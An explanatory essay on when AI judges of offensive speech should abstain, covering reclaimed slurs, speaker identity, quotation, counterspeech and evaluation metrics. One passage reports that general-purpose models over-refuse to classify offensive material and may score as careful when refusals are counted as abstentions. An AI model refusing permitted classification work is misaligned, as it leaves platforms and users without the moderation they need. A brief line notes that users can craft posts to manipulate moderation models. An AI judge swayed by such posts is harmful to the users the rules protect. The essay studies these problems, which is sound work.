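# When an AI Judge of Offensive Speech Should Abstain for Lack of Context

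## What an AI judge of offensive speech decides, and what the text can leave out

Content moderation means deciding which posts a website leaves up and which it takes down. Platforms now use software for much of this work. An AI judge of offensive speech is a program that reads a post and gives a verdict on whether the post breaks a written rule against slurs, insults or attacks on a group. Some verdicts depend on facts that the post does not contain.

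The sentence "You f-words are all the same", where "f-word" masks a slur for gay men, can appear in different contexts. A gay man might write it to three gay friends after they all order the same drink. A stranger might write it under a couple's wedding photo. A student might post it, without quotation marks, to record what somebody shouted at him on the bus. A cartoonist might use it as the caption to a drawing of a red-faced man shouting at two garden gnomes.

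Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the rule for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, clearly requires the removal of only the stranger's post. Meta removes slurs aimed at people, but it allows speakers to use a slur for themselves or in an empowering way, to repeat one in order to report or condemn it, and to attribute one to someone else in satire that mocks him. The four posts have identical words but different writers, audiences and surrounding material, and a judge that receives only the sentence has none of this information. Missing context here means a fact outside the text that would change the verdict if the judge had it.

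### From a written rule to an action

In moderation, the platform first writes a rule. A judge then compares the post with the rule and outputs either a verdict or a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the likelihood of a violation. Other software uses that output to leave the post up, remove it, or hold it for a human reviewer.

The last step can be as simple as comparing a score with two cut-offs. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) built a pipeline that allowed posts scoring below 0.031, flagged posts scoring above 0.80 and sent everything in between to review. They chose the cut-offs on 738 English posts to send as few as possible to review while letting through at most 5 per cent of the hateful posts and flagging at most 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Cut-offs like these don't record why a post was sent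 to review.

For most of the past decade the judge in the pipeline was a trained classifier, and the best known was Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day. Perspective scored the toxicity of a short text without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation, so it would have given the sentence above the same score in all four settings. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with migration.

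The builder of a traditional classifier collects thousands of labelled examples, and the classifier infers a boundary from them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier never receives the policy as input. The large language models that replace these classifiers can take the policy and the post together in a prompt, an approach that *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes under that name. Changing the policy then means editing a paragraph instead of retraining a model.

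The newer approach also has drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading models, which are also slow and expensive to run on all content. Internally, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that the larger model then assesses. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Google staff, describes the same division of labour more widely, with language models kept for ambiguous cases such as sarcasm. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that prompts alone are too unstable to deliver what platforms expect, partly because users can write posts that manipulate the model.

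Platforms are adopting language models for moderation. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which people remain responsible for policies and the highest-impact decisions. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, language models have already taken over more than half of Meta's human review requests.

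A prompt can also include context. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a template that gives the account's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts along with the content to be judged. So whether a fact is missing depends partly on what the builder chose to send. The gay man's bio might settle his case, but the student's post might need a reply from the student.

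### Three reasons for doubt

An AI judge may have good reason to give a middling score because a fact is missing, people disagree about the value at stake, or the model is weak. These causes need very different remedies, but the score alone doesn't distinguish them.

When a fact is missing, the remedy is to get it. A practitioner quoted in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) described "so much missing context" even under a solid policy, and the difficulty of telling friendly banter from real harm. It is less certain how often missing context changes a ruling. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), one group of crowd-workers labelled 250 comments alone and another labelled them with the preceding comment shown. The labels differed on 13 comments, or 5.2 per cent. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) found that 5.3 per cent of labels changed in a larger set. Both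 results are old, but they concern human readers, so newer models do not overturn them. However, the only context added in either experiment was the parent comment. Labellers were not told who was speaking, which is what decides the case of the four friends.

In a contested case, people disagree about the text even when they know all the relevant facts, so more information will not help and somebody with authority has to decide. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, models moderation as a choice between leaving a post up, removing it and escalating it. Yadav treats escalation as a transfer of authority, because a contested post may have no objectively right answer for a reviewer to find. On this view, when half the raters call a post toxic, the split reflects a difference in values, not a 50 per cent chance that removal is wrong.

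Evidence of such splits is easy to find but harder to interpret. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, had three people label each of nearly 3,000 Reddit comments while able to see the thread. Agreement on whether a comment might be toxic averaged 0.42 across six languages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers then reviewed 47 English comments to find out why the labels differed. Many differences were mistakes, or answers that could both be true. Most of the rest were what the researchers called subjective, meaning that the labellers read the comment differently but accepted each other's reading as valid. Even these may not all reflect different values. A thread leaves out a lot about the people writing in it, and some of the differences might have disappeared if the commenters had explained what they meant.

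Working moderators disagree too. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities, from a period ending in November 2022, and found that about one in seven was part of a case in which moderators made opposite decisions. That figure overstates how often moderators' values clash, because bots took part in 46 per cent of the disputed actions. Typically, a bot removed a comment and a person restored it, which suggests that the filter was crude. Disputes involving only people account for about 7 per cent of all actions. The communities studied were mostly political or controversial.

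The problem is a weak model when the judge is wrong or unsure about a post even though the text contains what a competent reader needs and informed readers would agree. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues isolated this problem almost perfectly by running 3,017 posts through their pipeline in English and again in a mixture of Tamil and English, keeping the meaning as close as they could. The action changed for 26.5 per cent of the pairs, and the share sent to human review rose from 13.8 to 29.7 per cent. No facts had been lost and nobody's values had changed. The detector, a multilingual version of the older BERT model trained here only on English posts, handled mixed text badly. The remedy is better training, since sending the extra posts to reviewers only shifts the work to them.

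A builder can sort doubtful posts by showing several competent people the text alone, then giving them the facts. If they agree from the text and the judge does not, the model needs work. If they agree only once they have the facts, context was missing. If they stay divided, the case is contested. A post can have more than one of these problems. The gnome cartoon may need its drawing before anyone can judge it, and some readers will object to the slur even then.

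The written rule can also specify in advance what to do when a fact remains unknown. Meta's rule on slurs says that where the speaker's intention is unclear, the company "may remove content". A removal can follow this rule and still misjudge what the speaker meant. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, describes five posts from 2025 that used slurs self-referentially or positively, which Meta removed and then restored after the Board raised the appeals.

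The same three problems arise in other classification tasks that depend on values. Suppose a program has to judge from a story whether a man did wrong by reading his sister's letters. The story may omit that she asked him to. People who know she did not ask may still disagree about whether fear for her safety excuses him. Or the story may be clear and the program may misread it.

### Abstaining, deferring, asking and refusing

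A judge abstains when it gives no verdict and says that it lacks the information to reach one. For the f-word sentence, it would report that the ruling depends on who wrote it and to whom. A judge defers when it abstains and passes the case to someone else, usually a human reviewer, ideally with that explanation attached. A judge can also ask for a particular fact, such as the parent post, and may rule once it has it. A judge refuses when it declines the task because the material or the request seems harmful. A model that answers "I can't help with hateful language" has refused, and the platform doesn't learn what would make a ruling possible.

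Research on language models often merges these reasons for abstaining. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusal to answer a query and gives three grounds for it: the query cannot be answered as it stands, the model lacks confidence, or the query or answer conflicts with human values. The first ground covers missing context, and the second covers a weak model. The third is mostly about harm and covers contested values only when someone asks the model for its own opinion.

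The merged definition is workable for a general chatbot, but it fails for a judge of offensive speech because such a judge routinely handles offensive material. Kath and colleagues describe over-refusal as a known weakness of general-purpose models in this role, because safety training that steers a model away from offensive content interferes with classifying it. If a test counts refusals as abstentions, a model that refuses too often will appear careful.

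### The measures

Suppose a judge receives 100 posts, rules on 80 and abstains on 20. Its coverage, the share of posts it rules on, is 80 per cent. If 4 of the 80 verdicts are wrong, its selective risk, the error rate on those verdicts, is 4/80, or 5 per cent. Selective risk can also weight errors by severity. If three of the errors are wrongful removals with a weight of 1 each and the fourth is a missed attack with a weight of 3, selective risk is 6/80, or 0.075 per verdict. Selective risk means little without coverage, because a judge can often lower it by ruling on fewer posts.

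Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a judge gives 50 posts a 0.9 probability of breaking the rule, about 45 of them should break it. Expected calibration error groups posts by stated probability and averages the gaps between stated and actual rates, weighted by group size. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments, using the share of human raters who called a comment toxic as the reference, and found an error of 0.25. Where the model gave 0.97, an average of only 49 per cent of raters agreed. Good calibration does not supply missing context. If 60 per cent of posts with a certain wording are attacks, a score of 0.6 for each is perfectly calibrated but does not settle whether a particular post is an attack.

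AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless post, with ties counting half. If two violations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless posts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the violation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a violation and a harmless post, so AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. Halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged but could ruin calibration, so a judge needs to be checked for both ranking and calibration.

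F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that were violations, with recall, the share of violations that the judge caught. Suppose 16 of the posts in the earlier example of 80 verdicts broke the rule. The judge flagged 18 posts, of which 15 were violations, and missed one violation. Precision is 15/18, recall is 15/16, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 30/34, or 0.88. F1 depends on which class is the target. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, audited moderation models on 300 posts containing slurs, with reclaimed use (a slur used with pride or closeness by the group it targets) as the target class. One model, WildGuard, almost never gave that answer. Its F1 was 0, while its accuracy, the share of all answers that were right, was 0.37.

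Accuracy flatters a judge when one class dominates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the running example, the judge matches the human labels on 76 of 80 posts, an agreement rate of 0.95. The judge flags 22.5 per cent of posts and the human labels mark 20 per cent as violations, so random labelling at those rates would produce agreement of 0.225 × 0.20 + 0.775 × 0.80 = 0.665. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.95 − 0.665)/(1 − 0.665), or 0.85. A judge that flagged nothing would match 80 per cent of the labels but have a kappa of 0. In Chance and Chang's audit, kappa between the models and community members ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all the slurs combined, close to chance and sometimes below it.

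Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works with any number of raters and allows missing labels. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For example, suppose three people label four posts: yes-yes-yes, no-no-no, yes-no-no, and no-no with one label missing. On average, each of the 11 labels differs from 2/11, or 0.18, of the other labels on the same post, which is the observed disagreement. Each differs on average from 0.51 of the ten other labels across all posts, which is the expected disagreement. Alpha is therefore 0.64. A low alpha shows that raters disagree, but not why, so whether they had the facts is worth checking before anyone treats the posts as contested.

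## Reclaimed slurs and the identity of the speaker

When members of a group reclaim a slur, they usually keep its spelling, so a reader often has to know who wrote a post to tell what the word means there. An in-group speaker belongs to the group the slur targets, and an out-group speaker does not.

### Two accounts of reclamation

Philosophers disagree about what changes when a group reclaims a slur, and the answer affects which fact a judge is missing. On Robin Jeshion's account, the word gains a second meaning in one of two ways. In pride reclamation, speakers use the word to express pride in belonging to the group and present it as an acceptable name for the group, as has happened with "queer". In insular reclamation, members use the word with each other to express camaraderie, but it remains unacceptable as a name for the group, as with the n-word. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026)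 used this account to design the annotation study in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*.

Once pride reclamation has succeeded, outsiders can use the word without insulting anyone, as when a straight lecturer advertises a course on queer history. In insular reclamation, by contrast, the friendly meaning exists only between members of the group, so a straight man who greets his gay friends with the f-word can use it only with its old meaning, however warmly he feels.

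In 2014, Claudia Bianchi proposed a rival account that compares reclaimed slurs to irony and does not give them a second meaning. Someone who says "lovely weather" in a downpour echoes a hopeful forecast to mock it. Similarly, a gay man who calls his friends the f-slur echoes the people who use it as an insult and makes clear that he rejects their attitude. Being gay helps him do this, because his friends will readily assume that he does not despise gay men. On this account, an outsider could sometimes echo the insult too if his listeners knew his views well enough, but he would probably fail in front of strangers.

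On Jeshion's account, the judge needs to know the speaker's group and, for insular uses, the audience's. On Bianchi's account, the judge needs to know the speaker's attitude, for which group membership is strong evidence. On both accounts, the sentence is acceptable when the gay man jokes with three gay friends and offensive when the stranger writes it under a couple's wedding photo. The accounts differ over a straight friend who joins in the joke. A platform has to settle that case in its written rule, because more information about the friend will not resolve it.

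### The same words from different speakers

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much the speaker's group changes readers' judgments. They took tweets by non-binary users, replaced the slur in each with a blank, and kept 109 of these templates. They then filled each blank with eight LGBTQ+ slurs in turn. Six transgender and non-binary annotators, two to each post, rated the posts for harm, first assuming the author was in-group and then out-group. They labelled 15.5 per cent of the posts harmful when they assumed an in-group author and 82.4 per cent when they assumed an out-group author.

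Part of that gap comes from the instructions. Dorn and colleagues defined harm with a list in which most items, such as using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority, counted only when an out-group member did them. Annotators who followed the list would therefore judge in-group authors more leniently.

The exceptions depended on how the author used the slur. Annotators were more likely to find an in-group post harmful when the author applied the slur to someone else. They were less likely to find an out-group post harmful when the author was quoting the slur, recalling an incident, discussing the word or answering an abuser. However, they also marked more of these out-group posts as uncertain.

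Chance and colleagues asked similar questions about 300 real posts, 100 each for the f-, n- and b-words. They recruited 21 annotators from the LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities that have reclaimed those words. The annotators saw only the text. They said what kind of reclamation was present if the author was in-group, whether the use was derogatory, whom the slur was aimed at, and what context it appeared in. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, first if the author was in-group and then if the author was out-group.

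Agreement among the annotators was low. Across all the questions, Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means chance agreement, was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Agreement was still low when the author's group was held constant. On whether to report a post by an in-group author, alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three words.

For the n-word from an out-group author, alpha was −0.06. This may not mean that the annotators disagreed much, because alpha can drop to zero even when almost everybody gives the same answer. If six people label ten posts and give 58 yeses and two noes, with the noes on different posts, alpha is −0.02. Here, nearly all the annotators may have wanted to report an outsider's use of the word.

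The annotators also found Jeshion's distinction hard to apply. They all gave the same answer about the kind of reclamation on only 3 to 7 per cent of posts, and that answer was almost always "neither". Some could not imagine a reclaimed use of the word in the post, and others could not tell pride from camaraderie in so short a text. A judge that has only the text would face the same difficulty.

Chance and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects people's different histories with these words, and their interviews support this. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they thought it belonged to gay men and was therefore an out-group word for them. A profile that says "LGBTQ+" would not reveal that. But the annotators also could not see the thread or the author's profile, and did not know whom the author was addressing. Two of them read a tweet about a "lemonade moment"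 in opposite ways, because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. More context might therefore resolve some of the disagreement, but some would remain, and the labels do not show how much of each there is.

The author's group seemed to matter least when the text was hostile. Annotators tended to give the same answer for in-group and out-group authors when they called a use derogatory, and were more likely to change their answer when they saw pride reclamation. These patterns were not statistically significant, but they fit the exceptions that Dorn and colleagues found. The speaker's group often matters but does not always settle the verdict. A gay man can use the f-slur to attack another gay man, and a straight man can repeat it to object to it. An author can also be in-group for one slur and out-group for another, and 25 of the 300 posts contained more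 than one of the three slurs.

The sample is small and unusual. The annotators came from Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people who work in AI, and about half of the 41 people invited to label posts completed the task. The paper gives conflicting numbers of annotators for the f- and b-words (six and nine in one place, nine and six in another). Chance and colleagues picked posts that another toxicity classifier had scored as highly toxic or not toxic, so the results do not show how often such cases arise on a platform. They do not claim that their findings generalize. The low alphas are good evidence that in-group members can disagree, but only weak evidence of how much disagreement there is in any whole community.

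### The speaker that Perspective's scores fit

Perspective API gave each post one score, regardless of who wrote it. Chance and colleagues compared its score for identity attacks with the share of annotators who would report the post. The average gap was 0.30 when annotators assumed the author was in-group and 0.22 when they assumed the author was out-group, so the scores matched annotators' judgments better for out-group authors.

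| Slur | Alpha, all questions | Alpha, reporting an in-group author | Alpha, reporting an out-group author | Perspective's gap, in-group author | Perspective's gap, out-group author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | 0.06 | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| b-word | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The n-word accounts for the whole difference between in-group and out-group authors. For posts containing it, the gap was 0.42 for in-group authors and 0.14 for out-group authors, and Perspective never scored such a post below 0.40. Without the n-word, the average gaps for the two groups would be about 0.25 and 0.26. A Black user who wrote the word to a friend was therefore likely to receive a score more appropriate for an outsider's use of it.

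Some of Perspective's large errors were on posts that a competent reader can understand without knowing who wrote them. For example, it gave a high toxicity score to a joke about smoking 20 cigarettes at once because the joke used a British word for cigarettes that is also a short form of an anti-gay slur.

### Language models on the same posts

In November 2026 Chance and Chang published their audit of eight systems, four built for moderation and four general-purpose, on the same 300 posts. Each system either labeled the slur as reclaimed or derogatory or gave an output that Chance and Chang converted into one of those labels. Agreement with the annotators' majority vote, measured by kappa, was close to chance overall, and for the n-word kappa was negative for nearly every system. WildGuard's F1 was 0 because it flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its developers designed it mainly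 to screen requests to chatbots.

One of the eight systems was OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which returns scores for categories such as hate and harassment. Chance and Chang report written labels and reasons from it but do not explain how they obtained them, so its individual results are hard to use. They also do not say in the text which system reached the highest kappa, 0.30.

The low scores partly reflect the audit's design. The human labels came from the question that supposed an in-group author, but the basic prompt did not tell the models to suppose this. The annotators' majority is also an unreliable standard. On whether a use was reclaimed, their alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. Annotators agreed no more often than chance on the n-word, so no judge could be expected to match their majority reliably there. The models also did best on the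 b-word and worst on the n-word.

The audit also used old models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, all from 2024. More importantly, none of the systems was allowed to abstain. Even if a model detected that the answer depended on the author, it had to choose a label, so the audit doesn't show whether these models could detect when a fact they needed was missing.

Chance and Chang also tested whether better instructions would help. They used ShieldGemma, a Google model that reads a written policy and returns the probability that a text violates it. When they added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 for reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the statement lowered the probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the reductions were almost the same, at 0.15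 and 0.13.

The model had mostly become more lenient, and leniency improves scores on these posts because about 59 per cent of them are reclaimed uses. A judge that called every post reclaimed would have an F1 of 0.74. On a platform where most uses of a slur are attacks, the same change to the policy could do more harm than good.

The general-purpose models received a longer prompt that defined both labels and told them to assume an in-group author. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, while Llama 3 and WildChat, an older chat model, got worse. It is impossible to tell which addition caused these changes. The models' explanations also picked up wording from the definitions. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in their explanations of why a use was derogatory. A builder who reads such explanations to check whether the judge has understood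 a post may find little more than wording repeated from the prompt.

### Telling the judge who is speaking

If the speaker's group is the missing fact, supplying it should improve the verdict. Dorn and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, so their results are dated. They first asked each model to score posts for harm with no information about the author, then added a sentence such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post." On in-group posts, this raised GPT-3.5's F1 for detecting harm from about 0.30 to 0.39 and left the other two models almost unchanged. Four worked examples with explanations helped two of the models more, raising GPT-3.5 to 0.47 and LLaMA 2 to 0.53, but Mistral fell to 0.30.

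The added sentence helped more with posts by outsiders, where LLaMA 2's F1 rose from 0.65 to about 0.80. Even so, the models made poor use of the speaker's identity, the decisive fact they were given. A rule that flagged every out-group post and passed every in-group one would have agreed with the annotators roughly four times in five.

The models also missed the speaker's identity when the post itself indicated it. In 464 cases, the annotators agreed that the wording showed an in-group author, for example by referring to the group as "some of us". With the basic prompt, only 5 per cent of the posts that GPT-3.5 flagged in this set were harmful. Nothing important was missing from these posts, so the model needed to interpret them better rather than abstain.

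More recent tests have used real profiles. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams tried to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in social media posts. For Italian and Spanish posts, a team could enter one system that read only the post and another that also read the author's biography. Of the 24 entries that allow a comparison, including the organisers' own baselines, 15 scored lower with the biography, although the organisers had expected it to help. The largest gain was 0.03 and the largest loss was 0.15, in F1 averaged over the reclaimed and non-reclaimed classes.

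The teams' explanation is that many biographies contained only phrases such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", which reveal nothing about whether the author belongs to the group. The biographies also had less room to improve results, because vocabulary alone was enough to classify many posts. In the Italian test posts, three altered spellings of one slur appeared only in reclaimed uses, while just 5 of 456 posts containing "trans" counted as reclaimed. Most teams used small models. The one team that used a proprietary language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, gained 0.01 in Italian from the biographies and lost 0.01 in Spanish.

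*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) describes a more deliberate attempt to infer the author's identity. A language model guessed from each tweet and biography whether the tweet's author showed an affiliation with the LGBTQ+ community. The researchers trained a small model on these guesses and combined it with another that detected reclaimed slurs. The combined system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler system that read the same text. Neither difference was statistically significant.

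Their data also show why affiliation could not have determined whether a post was a reclaimed use. The language model marked about 40 per cent of the authors as affiliated, but only 19 per cent of the Italian posts and 15 per cent of the Spanish ones were reclaimed uses. Even if affiliated authors wrote all of these, more than half of their posts were not reclaimed uses.

A biography is therefore a poor substitute for knowing who is speaking. It is less clear how a current model would use reliable information about the speaker, since none of these studies gave that information to a leading model from 2026.

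### Friendly words and harmless slang

Judges also flag language from these communities when the speaker's identity should make no difference. For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 sentences of queer slang from subtitles, Reddit and podcasts, and kept only those that annotators considered harmless. They ran two small, older classifiers on these sentences. The toxicity filter for Dolma, a training dataset for language models, flagged 7.81 per cent, and HateBERT flagged 31.16 per cent. Reclaimed slurs received the highest scores, along with some drag slang, such as "throw shade". A judge does not need to know the speaker's sexuality to assess "throw shade", so it should not abstain for lack of that information.

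Veloso and colleagues also asked annotators whether each sentence showed that its author was in-group. The volunteers' agreement with the main annotator on this question was only 0.22 on Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance, compared with 0.66 on whether the sentence was harmful. If people cannot agree on whether a speaker seems to be in-group, an AI judge has little basis for guessing it from style.

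A slur is harder to judge in a friendly sentence. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on 1.3 million generated sentences about 125 groups. A minority of the sentences were neutral or positive, such as "All [slur] are great people." According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation endpoint treated the slur as harmful even in these sentences, while the other systems seemed to go by overall sentiment. Neither approach suits every speaker, because an in-group author may be expressing pride, while an outsider may insult the people he means to praise. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, but they still can't determine who wrote a sentence from its text alone.

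In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models in September 2026 on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short cases. All four exceeded 0.95 in balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on hateful cases and on harmless ones. The models still seemed to wrongly flag harmless cases about some groups more often than others. When Wang and Song compared sentences that differed only in the group's name, most of this difference disappeared. They traced the difference to reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. A builder who looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss this problem.

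### Objections to judging by identity

A judge that allows a word from one person and removes it from another may seem unfair. One reply is that the same rule against attacking a group applies to everyone, and the speaker's identity is evidence of whether an attack took place. One can defend Meta's exception for people who use a slur to describe themselves in this way, since it is open to members of any group.

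This reply works better on Bianchi's account than on Jeshion's. If the speaker's attitude is what matters, an outsider can in principle show that he meant no harm. If an insular slur has no friendly meaning when an outsider uses it, the rule does give him less freedom, and the platform has to defend that openly. It could point out that people have used the word to degrade one group and not the other. Both people Chance and colleagues interviewed about the n-word thought that only in-group members should use it.

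Ignoring the speaker's identity also has unfair results. Removing every use of a slur silences the people the rule is meant to protect, while allowing every use that isn't openly hostile lets an outsider greet strangers with the n-word. A platform that doesn't consider who is speaking can choose between these outcomes but can't avoid both.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. Dorn and colleagues point out that publicly classifying someone as trans or non-binary can harm them, especially if they conceal their identity for safety. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to improve detection because it supports surveillance. One of their interviewees described losing a Facebook Marketplace account because the word "trans" appeared in their biography. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks of stereotyping and of violating privacy and consent. They state in their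 code repository that the system is not a tool for identifying anyone's LGBTQ+ identity.

Prediction is also not very accurate. Tedeschini and Fasulo's small model matched the larger model's predictions about affiliation 75 per cent of the time in Italian and 79 per cent in Spanish, and nobody checked those predictions against the writers' own accounts of their affiliation. A platform that relied on such a system would intrude on its users and misclassify many of them.

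A judge can consider identity without predicting it, by using what the author says in the post or has chosen to tell the platform for this purpose. It can abstain when the verdict depends on something that neither source provides. But this can disadvantage people who keep their identity private. A gay man who has not come out may have to choose between having his joke removed and explaining himself to a moderator, while his openly gay friend does not.

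People can also lie about who they are. Anyone can write "gay" in a biography, so a judge that accepted this as permission would be easy to fool. But a lie helps only when identity would change the verdict, and a threat to a gay couple breaks the rule whoever sends it. A simple context swap, judging the same words once with each kind of speaker attached, can identify the posts where a lie would help. For those posts, the risk of being deceived is one drawback of asking about the speaker's identity.

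## Quotation, irony and the rest of the conversation

Knowing who wrote a post helps less when the post repeats someone else's words. Philosophers distinguish between using a word to talk about the world and mentioning it to talk about the word itself or someone's choice of it. A man who writes "Dan is an f-word" uses the slur to insult Dan. If he writes "Someone on the bus called Dan an f-word, and the driver just laughed", he mentions the slur to report what another person said. Meta's rule depends on this distinction when it allows people to repeat a slur to condemn it.

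### Counterspeech that repeats the abuse

Counterspeech is speech that answers hateful speech to oppose it. It often repeats the words it opposes, as in "Why do you think it's funny to call him an f-word?" A judge that flags the abusive phrase wherever it appears will flag both the attack and the reply.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured how often models confuse mentioning harmful language with using it. They paired hateful or misleading statements with replies that opposed them. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words. In the first task, a model had to classify each text as using the harmful language or mentioning it. In the second, it had to classify whether the text was hate speech or, for the other pairs, misinformation. A perfect model would flag every original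 statement and none of the replies.

On the hate-speech pairs, GPT-4 mistook 20 per cent of the replies for uses. In the second task, it wrongly flagged 8.9 per cent of the replies as hate speech and missed 20 per cent of the hateful statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 11 per cent of the replies, and Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20 per cent. GPT-4 was over three times as likely to flag a reply if it had mistaken it for a use in the first task. This doesn't prove that one mistake caused the other, because a confusing reply may be hard to classify in both tasks.

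Better evidence comes from teaching the model the difference between using hateful language and mentioning it. Gligorić and colleagues added definitions of both to GPT-4's prompt, told it that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave it worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The share of counterspeech that it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9 to 1.6 per cent. The instruction alone reduced that share to 5.4 per cent, and the examples alone to 5.0 per cent. The share of hateful statements that GPT-4 caught fell from 80 to 78 per cent.

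That looks like a good trade, but it depends on the mix of posts. Among 1,000 counterspeech replies and 1,000 attacks, the longer prompt would spare about 73 replies and let through about 24 more attacks. If attacks outnumber counterspeech by more than about three to one, the extra attacks let through would outnumber the replies spared. A platform might still prefer the longer prompt in that case, but it should know its ratio of attacks to counterspeech.

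Counterspeech can also be rude. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, used Perspective to score posts in 104 hate communities on Reddit. Counterspeech scored 88 per cent higher for toxicity than other posts without hate speech, but lower than hate speech. Some of this gap may arise because Perspective handles mentions of offensive language poorly. The rest suggests that a judge needs to distinguish hostility towards a person who posts abuse from hostility towards the group that person abused.

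The problem has outlasted the old models that Gligorić and colleagues tested. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services removed too much counterspeech and too many reclaimed slurs. In their 2026 audit of older models, Chance and Chang also asked the models to choose from eight descriptions of how a slur functioned in a post, including quotation, counterspeech, recollection and sarcasm. Adding definitions to the prompt improved most models' accuracy overall but lowered it for the b-word. It also led WildChat to give only three of the eight answers.

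*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a newer test that uses pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in Latin letters. The two sentences in a pair share a slur and a subject, but one is misogynistic and the other condemns the slur. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly. The best of five simple classifiers labelled 93 per cent of single sentences correctly but only 82 per cent of pairs. A leading language model labelled all 416 sentences correctly, but it had helped to write them, so its score is closer to an upper limit than to a fair measure of its ability.

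### Which quotations call for abstention

A judge should give a verdict on a quotation when the text shows both that the author is quoting someone else and what the author thinks of the words. The post "A boy in my class called me an 'f-word' today. Nobody should have to hear that at school" leaves no real doubt about either. Flagging it would be a misreading, and abstaining would make someone who is reporting abuse wait for a review that adds nothing.

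Quotation marks alone don't show whether an author endorses the quoted words. In "As my grandfather used to say, 'never trust an f-word'", the reader can see whose words they are but can't tell whether the author is proud of his grandfather or ashamed of him. Models may also wrongly treat quotation marks as a sign of offence. In the test by Gligorić and colleagues, GPT-4 flagged 29 per cent of hate-speech replies that contained quotation marks and 7 per cent of those that didn't. The evidence is thin, since these percentages are consistent with two flagged replies out of seven and six out of 83, but the misinformation replies showed the same pattern.

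The student who posted "You f-words are all the same" to record what somebody shouted at him is an even harder case, because nothing in the text shows that he is quoting. Informal writing often omits quotation marks. Song lyrics raise the same problem, as when someone posts a line containing the n-word as a caption because he is listening to the song. A judge may recognise a famous line, but probably not one from a friend's demo. Even a famous line can be an attack if someone posts it under a Black stranger's photo, so the judge needs to know where the line appeared as well as where it came from.

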